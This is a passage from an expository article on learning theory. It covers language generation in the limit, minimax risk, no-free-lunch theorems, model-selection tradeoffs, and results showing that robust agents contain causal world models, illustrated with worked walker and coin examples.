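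The adversary no longer controls the order, but the worst-case distribution can still make the strings that reveal the structure extremely rare. Knowing more about the probabilities can solve this problem. For example, on an endless row with fair coin flips, a walker has less than a 1% chance of making 100 moves without passing square 5. After seeing a few walks of 100 moves that don't pass square 5, a learner that knows the flips are fair can all but rule out the endless row, but a learner that knows only which records are possible can't.

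With random samples, we can bound how fast the probability of error falls for the tasks that are possible. For generation, Kalavasis and colleagues count an error whenever the trained generator could produce an invalid string or repeat a training example. They prove that, for every countable list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's procedure has an error probability of at most C·e^(−cn) after n samples. For identifiable lists, the probability of misidentifying the language falls almost as fast. The constants C and c depend on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many samples are enough.

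### Soundness and completeness

The cautious generator on the rows is sound, meaning that it produces only valid records. But if the row is endless, it is never complete, because at every stage some valid records go further than any it has seen. A generator that allows every record possible on the endless row is complete whatever the row's true length, but it is unsound on every finite row.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If a list is not identifiable, no model that generates one token at a time can be relied on to become both sound and complete. Their proof builds on Gold's result that any countable list becomes identifiable when the learner sees every possible string correctly labeled as valid or invalid. The learner guesses the first language that fits all the labels, and the negative examples, which are the strings labeled invalid, rule out languages that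 are too large. A sound and complete generator could supply these labels, since anyone could check whether it is able to produce a given string. Its owner could then identify K from valid strings alone, which is impossible when the list is not identifiable.

Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback after they have learned from text, since this feedback includes negative examples. But the theorem requires every string to be labeled eventually, and human feedback covers only a tiny fraction of them, so the theorem supports the use of negative examples more than it supports the results of training with them.

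Completeness can also come in degrees. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) reviews how much of K a generator can cover while eventually avoiding invalid strings. If someone ranks the strings of K, for example by importance, one generator can always cover at least half of the ranking in the long run. No generator can do better in general, even if it knows K, because it produces one string for each string the adversary presents, and a string the adversary presents first doesn't count as new.

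Good overall coverage can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei arrange strings so that those with similar properties lie close together, and also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region. For some lists, the guaranteed local coverage is zero. If the strings are arranged along more than one dimension, the best generator for one language may have to do worse on another, so a designer has to choose which possible languages to favour.

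All these theorems concern only which strings a model can produce, not how often. By this standard, a model that gives an impossible move a probability of one in a billion is as unsound as the three-move model, which gives it at least 1/4. Experiments on trained models can measure soundness as a rate, so the impossibility result doesn't rule out a model that is almost sound and almost complete.

### How much memory does it take?

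Most of this theory allows the learner to remember every string it has seen. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) examines what a learner can achieve with limited memory. It considers languages that a finite automaton with at most s states can recognise. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving from state to state, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. The five-square row needs six states, one for each square and one for records that already contain an impossible move.

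There are finitely many automata with s states and an alphabet of k symbols, so a learner can in principle identify the right one. With six states and two symbols, there are at most about 139 billion. The learner can order the automata so that smaller languages come before larger ones, and always choose the first automaton that accepts every string seen so far, but it has to remember those strings.

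Flammarion and colleagues describe a learner that remembers only its current candidate, checks each new string against it, and moves to the next candidate if the string doesn't fit. This can fail when a string that would have ruled out a candidate appears once, early on, and never again. They therefore order the candidates so that the learner settles on a language that differs from K in only finitely many strings, none longer than 2s − 2 symbols. The learner then drops all strings up to that length from its output, so what remains is valid and contains every longer string in K. With six states, the learner can miss only records of ten moves or fewer.

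The memory this takes grows only polynomially with s and k. Exact identification takes exponential memory, because the short strings may include an arbitrary set of exceptions that the learner must store. Flammarion and colleagues prove this by showing that a learner with less memory could be used to transmit a long message in fewer bits than the message contains. Any learner with less than exponential memory must also misclassify exponentially many strings, whether by omitting valid ones or including invalid ones.

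This barrier depends on the adversary. Flammarion and colleagues also show that if every string in K keeps recurring, the small-memory learner identifies K exactly. With i.i.d. samples, every string with positive probability keeps recurring with probability one, so polynomial memory is enough in the limit. Identification may take very long when some strings are rare, and the guarantee doesn't limit computing time.

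### Equal test loss, different functions

Even if a model has learned the distribution perfectly, so that its expected loss is as low as possible, this doesn't determine everything the model computes. It also makes predictions for inputs that never occur in the data, and test loss averages only over inputs that do.

Two position trackers for the five-square row could respond differently to RRRRR, a sequence no walker can produce there. One keeps its count at 5 and predicts L. The other raises its count to 6 and gives L and R equal probability. Both average 0.75 bits per move on real walks, and no held-out walk will reveal the difference. Someone might well use RRRRR to test what either model has learned about the end of the row, but the training data contain no answer to compare with.

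Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. They trained it on strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as *aaabbb*. These strings obey two rules. The numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* follows a *b*. The prompt *abaa* breaks the second rule, so it has no valid completion, but a model could still satisfy the first rule by adding *bb*.

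On prompts of eight letters that broke the second rule, the network's completions followed the first rule, keeping the numbers equal, 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. An untrained network's completions never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more networks with an extra loss term, one using helpful examples and the other misleading ones. All three trained networks reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule. The 43.7% must therefore come from the network's inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. That bias favoured the rule to a surprising degree, although the network still broke it more often than not.

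In real text almost any prompt has some probability, however small, so the loss depends at least slightly on a model's predictions for almost every prompt. Reizinger and colleagues prove that this dependence can be too weak to guarantee in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution that has this ability and construct another that lacks it, with an expected log loss higher by no more than any chosen amount ε. They change only the predictions after long prompts full of examples. Such prompts become rarer as they grow longer, so the effect on the average loss can be made arbitrarily small.

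Two networks that compute the same function on every input can still differ in what they learn next. Developers often train a finished model further on new data, and the result depends on the model's parameters as well as its current outputs. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which two models with the same pre-training loss differed by 10% in accuracy after further training.

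### What a preference for simple functions can recover

If several structures fit the loss equally well, the one a model learns depends on the inductive bias of the learning procedure. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* that, under certain assumptions, a preference for simple functions can pick out the true one.

In their set-up, hidden variables z produce the data x through a function ψ, so that x = ψ(z). A model has learned the world model if its internal representation recovers the hidden variables, apart from simple changes such as their order. When the hidden variables are continuous, the data alone don't determine them. A transformation can always turn them into independent variables that each follow the same bell curve. With two variables, these form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud mixes the variables but leaves their distribution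 unchanged, so undoing the first transformation after the rotation gives a new set of hidden variables that fits the data equally well.

To measure simplicity, Zhang and colleagues let each hidden variable be either 1 or −1. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products of them, and the function's degree is the largest number of variables in any one product. For example, z₁ has degree 1, and z₁z₂, which is 1 when the two variables agree and −1 when they differ, has degree 2.

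A model can compute the answer to a task directly from the data, or it can compute a representation first and work from that. Zhang and colleagues measure the complexity of a solution by adding up the degrees of its parts. For a single task, the direct solution is never more complex, so a preference for low complexity does not favor recovering the hidden variables. With many tasks, the representation counts toward the total only once and can simplify the remaining computation for every task that uses it.

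The model won't necessarily choose the true variables. Instead of z₁ and z₂, it could store z₁ and z₁z₂, which contain the same information because multiplying them gives z₂. Reporting z₂ then has degree 2 instead of 1, and reporting whether z₁ and z₂ agree has degree 1 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps the necessary information gives the same average task complexity as the number of tasks grows. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables come up even slightly more often, the representation with the lowest average complexity consists of exactly those variables, possibly reordered and with some signs flipped.

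The result needs these assumptions:

- Each hidden variable has two possible values, and every combination of values occurs.
- The data determine the hidden variables completely.
- The number of tasks grows without limit, and the model solves each one exactly.
- Training finds the solution with the lowest total degree.
- The mix of tasks favours those that are simple in terms of the true variables, and includes some of degree 1, in which the answer gives a hidden variable directly.

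Zhang and colleagues see the need for degree-1 tasks as a limitation, but they note that the required probability is tiny when there are many variables, and they expect that it can often be zero. The broader assumption about the mix of tasks matters more. If most tasks were to determine whether z₁ and z₂ agree, the same procedure would select z₁ and z₁z₂. Zhang and colleagues say that next-token prediction amounts to solving many tasks at once, and they cite evidence that real tasks tend to be simple. It is a further question whether those tasks are simple in terms of the variables that generate the data.

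Recovering the variables is also not enough to recover how they affect each other. Under the theorem, a model could recover X and Y, the two variables that agree 90% of the time, but not which one causes the other. Zhang and colleagues assume no causal structure among the hidden variables and leave it for future work.

When the assumptions hold, using the right variables can make a large difference outside the training distribution. In a second theorem, only a limited number of the hidden variables can be −1 during training, but any combination can occur in testing. For certain high-degree tasks, a direct solution and one built on the true variables both have zero error on new samples from the training distribution. On the broader test distribution, the direct solution's mean squared error exceeds 1, which is worse than always answering 0, while the solution built on the true variables still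 has zero error.

All of this depends on a network's architecture, because that affects which functions are simple for it. If these don't match the functions that are simple in terms of the true variables, the representation that is simplest for the network can be a complicated mixture of those variables. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network can fit a curve like x³ closely within the range of its training data but fits it poorly outside that range. When they replaced half of the units in each layer with ones that either square their input or pass it on unchanged, the networks extended the curves much better.

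Zhang and colleagues made a similar change to a transformer that predicts the motion of thrown and colliding objects. Both versions had almost no error on the training data, but the modified one made smaller errors for objects with new sizes and starting speeds. They describe these experiments as small proofs of concept. In both cases, the improvement came from changing the network while keeping the data the same.

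## What does the minimax definition of success require?

How well a learning procedure performs depends on which structure produced the samples, which the people running it don't know. The minimax approach fixes a class of possible structures and evaluates each procedure by its performance on the structure where it does worst.

### Minimax risk, symbol by symbol

With n samples, the minimax risk of a structure class C is

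Rₙ(C) = inf_A sup_{S ∈ C} E_S[ℓ(A(D), S)]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- S is a generating structure, and D is a set of n i.i.d. samples from it.
- A is a learning procedure, and A(D) is the trained model it returns.
- ℓ(A(D), S) is the loss of that model when S is the true structure.
- E_S is the average over all the sets of samples that S could have produced. This average loss is the procedure's risk on S.
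- sup, the supremum, is the procedure's highest risk on any structure in C, or the limit its risks approach if none is highest.
- inf, the infimum, is the lowest such worst case that any procedure can achieve or approach.

*Minimax Theory*, a text from Carnegie Mellon University's statistics department, also defines the sample complexity of a class as the smallest n that brings the minimax risk down to a chosen level ε.

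A simple example is a class with two members, the row of five squares and the row of seven. Each sample is a walk of 100 moves, and the loss is 1 for naming the wrong row and 0 otherwise. One procedure answers "seven" if any walk goes past square 5 and "five" otherwise. It is never wrong on the five-square row. On the seven-square row it is wrong only if every walk stays on the first five squares, which happens about 0.9% of the time with one walk and 0.007% with two. With one walk, its worst-case risk is about 0.9%, so the minimax risk can't be higher than that. The minimax risk could be lower, because some other procedure might do better. A lower bound is harder to prove because the argument must cover every possible procedure.

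The definition needs a class because the infimum ranges over all procedures, including those that ignore the data. If the class contained only the five-square row, a procedure that always answers "five" would have zero risk without seeing any walks. Once the class also contains the seven-square row, that procedure has a worst-case risk of 1.

### Thirty examples and two classes

The choice of class can matter more than the number of samples. For example, a function can assign 0 or 1 to each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. A parity function does this by selecting some of the 20 positions and returning 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. Each position is either selected or not, so there are also 2²⁰ parity functions.

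A learner receives 30 random strings with their correct labels. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a wrong function fits a random example with probability 1/2 and fits all 30 with probability 2⁻³⁰. There are fewer than 2²⁰ wrong functions, so the probability that any of them fits all 30 is less than 2²⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A procedure that returns a parity function consistent with the examples therefore recovers the true one more than 99.9% of the time, whichever function that is.

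Now let the class contain every function from 20-bit strings to 0 or 1. The same 30 examples leave at least 1,048,546 strings unseen. For any unseen string, the functions that fit the examples can be paired so that each pair differs only on that string, so half assign it 0 and half assign it 1. Averaged over all these functions, any procedure is therefore wrong on half of the unseen strings, so for some function it is wrong on at least half. Flipping a coin for each string has an expected error of exactly one half, so the minimax risk on unseen strings is one half.

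Both cases could have the same true function, a parity function, and the same 30 examples. The guarantees differ only because the learner can rule out more functions in advance in one case.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a bound that also covers noisy labels. It applies to empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the function in a class that makes the fewest errors on the samples. With n samples and a finite class F, the chosen function's expected error exceeds that of the best function in F by at most √(ln|F| / (2n)). The bound guarantees an excess below ten percentage points with about 700 examples for the parity functions. For all functions on 20 bits, the same guarantee takes about 36 million examples, far more than the number of strings.

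In infinite classes, an assumption such as smoothness can limit the possibilities as a short list would. *Minimax Theory* gives the example of estimating a function's value at one point from noisy measurements elsewhere, when the function can't change faster than a fixed rate. With d input variables, the minimax error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the error takes 8 times as many samples when d is 1 and 4,096 times as many when d is 10.

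### The no-free-lunch theorem

The result for all functions on 20 bits is an instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, based on the previous mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three histories, and wrong all three times in one. The average error is therefore one half, whether a rule expects the past to continue or expects the opposite.

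Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the data, trains candidate procedures on the rest and picks the one that predicts the held-back part best. By Wolpert's argument, this choice has no more formal justification than picking the one that predicts worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) adds that scientists' preference for cross-validation must correspond to a bias towards some particular distribution over functions.

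Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging because treating all functions as equally likely assumes that the examples seen so far carry no information about the rest, and they find no good reason to assume this. They accept the weaker statement that every procedure fails in some situation where another succeeds. In a textbook version, for any procedure that has seen at most half of the possible inputs, there is a function on which its expected error is at least one quarter, although another procedure has no error on that function.

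This weaker statement is compatible with defending standard methods relative to a class of functions. If the class isn't too complex, empirical risk minimisation approaches the performance of its best function as the number of samples grows, whatever the data distribution. Picking the function with the most errors on the samples approaches the performance of the worst. The guarantee doesn't show that the class contains a good function, so the user needs separate reasons to believe that it does.

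*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) extends the argument to generative models. In its simplest example, a procedure must choose between two candidate models after training on true sentences, and neither candidate ever produces sentences like those in the training data. Whichever candidate it chooses, that model's output may be entirely false and the other's entirely true. Wu and colleagues concede that the example is artificial, but prove a similar result for training data that overlap with the output of both candidates.

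A guarantee becomes possible if the set of true sentences belongs to a class of finite VC dimension and the procedure is allowed to return models other than the candidates. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of items that a class can label in every possible way. On 20-bit inputs, it is 20 for the parity functions and over a million for the class of all functions.

### A game and its least favourable prior

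The formula for minimax risk describes a game. A learner chooses a procedure, and then an imagined opponent, whom statisticians call nature, chooses the structure on which that procedure does worst. The game is zero-sum because nature gains exactly what the learner loses.

The five-square row and the ring of eight squares make a small example. They produce the same records, so the learner can only guess between them. Let mistaking the row for the ring cost 3 and mistaking the ring for the row cost 1:

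| True structure | Loss if the learner answers "row" | Loss if the learner answers "ring" |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 0 | 3 |
| Ring | 1 | 0 |

A learner who always gives the same answer does best with "row", which loses at most 1. Answering "ring" at random a quarter of the time is better, because the expected loss is then 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 on the row and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 on the ring. If the true structure is itself chosen at random, the row with probability 1/4 and the ring with probability 3/4, both answers lose 3/4 on average, so no learner can guarantee an expected loss below 3/4.

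The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that these two values are equal in every zero-sum game with finitely many options if both sides may randomise. In statistics, nature's randomisation is a prior, a probability distribution over the structures. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) gives the statistical version. For a finite class, the minimax risk equals the highest average loss that nature can force by choosing a prior. A prior that forces this loss is called least favourable. In the example, the least favourable prior gives the row a probability of 1/4, which reflects the losses in the table, not how common rows are.

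The two values can differ when the class is infinite. In one example from Duanmu and colleagues, each side in effect names a whole number, and the side with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whichever side commits first loses, even if it randomises, because the other can name a number that is almost certainly larger. Duanmu and colleagues show that a version of the theorem still holds for all statistical problems if nature may also use priors with infinitely small probabilities.

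Wolpert's uniform distribution is a least favourable prior for the class of all functions. Under it, every procedure is wrong on half of the unseen strings on average, and a learner who flips a coin does no worse under any other prior. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore shows what is possible in the worst case, even if the uniform distribution does not describe the world.

Least favourable priors also help find minimax procedures. The Bayes procedure for a prior is the one with the lowest average loss under that prior. If its risk is the same on every structure, it is minimax, because any procedure with a lower worst case would also have a lower average under the prior. *Minimax Theory* applies this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After X heads in 100 tosses, the minimax estimate under squared error is (X + 5)/110, which is the share of heads after adding ten imaginary tosses,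 five of them heads. Its expected squared error is 0.0021 for every coin. The plain share of heads, X/100, has an expected squared error of 0.0025 for a fair coin, but it does better than the minimax estimate for any coin that lands heads less than 29% or more than 71% of the time.

*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) still uses this method. It studies how much data to collect before making a decision, and proves that a minimax strategy is the Bayes procedure for a symmetric least favourable prior.

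### How many tosses reveal a biased coin?

Every prior gives a lower bound on the minimax risk, since a procedure's worst case is at least as bad as its average. The two-point method, due to Lucien Le Cam, uses a prior that gives probability one half to each of two structures. For example, it shows how many tosses it takes to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + e:

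1. Let P₀ be the distribution of n tosses of the fair coin and P₁ that of the biased one. A rule that answers "biased" for some set B of outcomes is wrong with probability P₀(B) if the coin is fair and 1 − P₁(B) if it is biased.
2. These two error probabilities add up to 1 − (P₁(B) − P₀(B)). That is at least 1 − TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of outcomes.
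3. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2). Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P₁/P₀) when the coin is biased.
4. For one toss, KL = (1/2 + e) ln(1 + 2e) + (1/2 − e) ln(1 − 2e). Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, this is at most (1/2 + e)2e − (1/2 − e)2e = 4e².
5. The divergences of independent tosses add up, so for n tosses KL is at most 4ne² and TV is at most e√(2n).
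6. If both error probabilities are to be 1/4 or less, e√(2n) must be at least 1/2, so n must be at least 1/(8e²).

When e is 0.01, no rule can succeed at this level with fewer than 1,250 tosses. The simple rule of answering "biased" when more than 50.5% of tosses are heads needs about 4,550. Both figures are proportional to 1/e², so detecting a bias ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tosses. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives a similar bound and calls it remarkable that the proof covers all decision rules at once.

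In the walker example, the row and the ring produce walks with a total variation distance of zero, so no number of walks can tell them apart. A row of 60 squares and an endless row differ only when a walk passes square 60, which happens about once in 700 million walks. The total variation distance between n walks on one and n walks on the other is therefore at most n/700 million, so getting both errors down to 1/4 takes at least 350 million walks.

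### Prediction and recovery can give opposite verdicts

A minimax guarantee applies only to the loss in its definition. A procedure that always returns the position tracker and reports that the structure is a row makes optimal predictions on the class containing the row and the ring, whichever is true. If the loss is instead 1 for reporting the wrong structure and 0 otherwise, the procedure's worst-case risk is 1, the highest possible and twice that of a coin flip.

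Losses can conflict even when the samples do identify the structure. Imagine a statistician who has to decide whether a coin is fair and also estimate its probability of heads. If the verdict is "fair", the estimate is exactly 1/2, and otherwise it is the observed share of heads. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, are two standard rules for such decisions. Both accept an extra parameter, here the coin's bias, only if it makes the data sufficiently more probable. AIC requires the logarithm of the data's probability to rise by more than 1, and BIC requires it to rise by more than half of ln n. In the table, the error of the estimates is relative to that of always using the share of heads:

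| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a fair coin biased, 10,000 tosses | 16% | 0.2% |
| Calls a fair coin biased, 1,000,000 tosses | 16% | 0.02% |
| Worst-case squared error of the estimate, 10,000 tosses | 1.65 times | 5.2 times |
| Worst-case squared error of the estimate, 1,000,000 tosses | 1.65 times | 7.7 times |

With enough tosses, BIC almost certainly classifies any given coin correctly as fair or biased, whereas AIC still classifies about one in six fair coins as biased. The tradeoff is that BIC's worst-case error keeps growing relative to the error from using the share of heads as the estimate. The worst case is a coin whose bias is just too small for BIC to detect. That bias shrinks as the number of tosses grows, but more slowly than the error in the share of heads.

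Other procedures share this weakness of BIC. Casella (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, cites a 2005 proof by Yang that, in regression, procedures that reliably find the true model can't reach the minimax rate for prediction. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, prove a similar result for data from several overlapping sources, where the structure to recover is the number of sources. In a simple case, a rule like AIC achieves the best possible order of worst-case error in estimating the distribution. Any rule that eventually finds the right number of sources has a worst-case error that is larger by a factor that grows without limit.

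Their simulations, which use other distributions, show that recovery also depends on the amount of data. In one case with two sources, BIC found the right number in all 200 runs with 10,000 samples, and AIC did so in 88.5%. With 100 samples, AIC was right in 63% of runs and BIC in 49.5%.

The conflict depends on including the barely detectable cases in the class. Casella shows that one procedure can achieve both aims if the class excludes those cases. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) describes a method that combines the two strengths in some settings without this restriction, by averaging over models in a way that allows the best model to change as data accumulate.

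Some losses also take far fewer samples to reduce than others. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Adversarial Losses* (Singh, Uppal and colleagues, 2018) studies how accurately a distribution can be estimated from samples when the loss compares the averages of certain test functions under the true and estimated distributions. In eight dimensions, with a mild smoothness assumption, halving a standard loss that is sensitive to fine detail takes about 1,000 times as many samples. If the loss uses only very smooth test functions, halving it takes four times as many.

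A loss can reward a procedure that learns nothing general. Wu and colleagues point out that if all the training sentences are true, a model that only repeats them never produces a false one. Its worst-case risk is zero under a loss that counts only false output. They therefore also require the model's output to contain as much information as the source of the training data.

### One sample size for the whole class

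If the minimax risk falls to zero as n grows, the class has a uniform guarantee, meaning that one sample size is enough for every structure in it. A non-uniform guarantee also promises success on every structure, but the sample size may depend on which structure is true. The order of the quantifiers makes the difference:

- **Uniform:** there are a procedure and a number n such that, for every structure in the class, the procedure succeeds with n or more samples.
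- **Non-uniform:** there is a procedure such that, for every structure in the class, there is a number n with which it succeeds from then on.

When the class contains every coin, we can only decide non-uniformly whether a coin is exactly fair. BIC's chance of error tends to zero on each coin, but a coin with bias e takes at least 1/(8e²) tosses to distinguish from a fair one. Since e can be arbitrarily small, no number of tosses is enough for all coins, and the minimax risk stays at one half for every n, which is no better than guessing. If the class excludes every unfair coin with a bias smaller than 0.01, fewer than 10,000 tosses are enough to keep every error probability below 1/4.

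With a non-uniform guarantee, a developer knows the procedure will eventually succeed but can't calculate when, because that depends on the structure the procedure is supposed to find.

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, apply the same distinction to generation. For the arithmetic progressions with stray numbers, no single number of examples is enough for every language. But any one language has a fixed number of strays, so enough distinct examples will reveal its progression. Li, Raman and Tewari prove that every countable class of infinite languages has this kind of non-uniform guarantee. A uniform guarantee requires a number d such that, after any d distinct examples, the languages that still fit have infinitely many strings in common.

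They also prove that some classes allow generation but not prediction, and others the reverse. Generation is easier, for example, for the class of languages that contain every even number and some finite set of odd ones. A generator can keep producing new even numbers forever. Predicting whether a given odd number belongs to the language is much harder, because knowing whether other odd numbers belong doesn't help.

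### From a procedure to a trained model

Minimax risk evaluates procedures, but people who ask whether a model understands something usually mean one trained model. On the five-square row, a procedure that estimates the row's length can return exactly the same model as one that always returns a five-square tracker, even though the second procedure has infinite worst-case log loss on a class that includes longer rows. Unless understanding depends on how a model was produced, the model understands the row in both cases or in neither.

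A guarantee for a procedure supports a claim about one of its models only if the true structure belongs to the class and the training run follows the procedure that the guarantee covers. This is difficult to establish for neural networks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the boundary between the method and the class is contentious in deep learning.

The samples must also not have been misleading. A low expected loss limits this risk. If a procedure's expected loss is ε, the probability that the samples lead to a model with a loss above 10ε is at most one in ten. With the parity functions, a developer can also check whether only one of them fits the 30 examples. If so, and if the true function is a parity function, the model is certain to be correct. A developer whose only walk on the seven-square row happens to stay on the first five squares has no equivalent check.

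Even methods that seem to evaluate a particular model may instead evaluate the procedure that produced it. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error of models the procedure would fit to other datasets than to the error of the model in hand. With normally distributed noise and fixed inputs, the estimate is statistically independent of that model's error. Held-out samples do measure the finished model, but only under the loss and distribution the tester chose.

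Finally, the loss has to capture what we mean by understanding. A table that stores the answers for all 1,048,576 strings computes the same function as a short program that adds up the selected bits, so the two have equal loss under any measure that depends only on their answers. If understanding requires a representation of the rule, a guarantee under such a loss can't show that a model understands, even if the model is right about every string.

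## Is the worst case the right standard?

A procedure with low minimax risk does well on every structure in the class, including the one that suits it least. Few learning procedures used in practice come with such a guarantee, so requiring one needs a good reason. The best reason comes from research on agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of situations must contain a model of its world, however its developers built and trained it.

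### Robust decisions require causal knowledge

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision doesn't change the environment. Classification fits this description because a classifier receives some features, outputs a label, and scores a point if the label is right. The agent's regret, δ, is the gap between its expected payoff and that of the best possible decision rule.

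Someone then interferes with the environment, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value, and tells the agent what they did. The theorem requires the regret to stay at or below δ after every such change to any variable and every random mixture of changes. If δ is zero, an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can work out the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff, except in a few finely tuned environments. If δ is small but above zero, the errors in the observer's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

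The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose an agent sees X and earns a point for guessing Y, where X and Y are the two variables that agree in 90% of samples. Someone sets X to 1 and, with probability q, also sets Y to 0. If X causes Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.9(1 − q), so an optimal agent guesses 1 until q passes 4/9. If Y causes X, then setting X has no effect on Y, which is 1 with probability 0.5(1 − q), so the agent guesses 0 for every q above zero. We can therefore infer how X affects Y from the value of q at which the guess flips.

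A classifier used only on new samples from its training distribution doesn't meet the theorem's condition. For a learner with only i.i.d. samples, the theorem is often an impossibility result. Richens and Everitt point out that such a learner can't keep its regret low after every change unless the samples identify the causal structure, and samples of X and Y alone usually don't. Even unlabeled data from the changed environment can help. For example, if the distribution of X shifts after someone intervenes on Y, then Y must affect X.

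### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The second theorem concerns agents that act repeatedly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume an environment with finitely many states, in which action a takes the agent from state s to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach square 5 eventually, then be on square 4 at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

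The agent meets the regret condition if, for every goal of depth n or less,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent's chance of success must be at least 80% of the best possible chance for every goal. This is also a worst-case condition, but it takes the worst case over goals within one environment and applies to a finished agent, whereas minimax risk takes the worst case over structures and applies to procedures.

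An environment from Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, can show how the agent's choices reveal P. It has five squares in a row and two actions, L and R, each of which sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it is. Suppose that R succeeds 70% of the time, and that an observer who doesn't know this gives the agent the following goal. The agent must try R from the middle square ten times. If its very first action is L, it has bet that at most r of the tries will succeed, and if it is R, that more than r will. The observer repeats the question for different values of r:

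| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

An optimal agent changes its bet at r = 7. The observer can infer from that switch alone that R succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 tries, the switch comes at r = 70, which narrows the range to 69.4–70.4%. An agent with a δ of 0.4 may wait until r = 8 to switch, because at r = 7 the worse bet has 62% of the better bet's chance, above the required 60%. It can't switch any later, because at r = 8 the worse bet has only 18% of the better one's chance.

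Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and a goal depth of n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. Making this bound ten times smaller takes goals about a hundred times as deep. A weak agent can still reveal a lot if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.99, the agent only has to reach a hundredth of the best possible chance of success, but at a depth of a million the error is below 0.01.

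The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error at n = 101 and δ = 0.2 can be 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the transition exists.

### Which agents and predictors does the theorem leave out?

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state, even though its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. When asked to move right from the middle square, such an agent picks R whether R succeeds 10% or 90% of the time.

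The theorem also does not cover environments that change over time, or those in which a mistake can be permanent, because some states then become unreachable. When the theorem does apply, it shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. The agent also does not have to know how variables within one state affect each other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

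Much of this doesn't carry over to predictors trained on samples. It is surprising that an agent that outputs only actions contains probabilities, but a next-step predictor outputs them anyway. The open question about a predictor is whether it tracks a hidden state, such as the walker's square, and the theorem assumes that the agent can see the state at every step. A low log loss also doesn't satisfy the regret condition, because it is an average over recorded sequences and not a guarantee for every goal. On the row of 101 squares, a predictor that ignores the ends adds 0.01 bits per move to its log loss, but an agent that ignores them would do badly at any goal that depends on what happens there. Developers often turn a predictor into an agent through further training, and the theorem applies if that agent meets the condition. However, it doesn't show whether the agent's knowledge came from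 the samples or from the later training.

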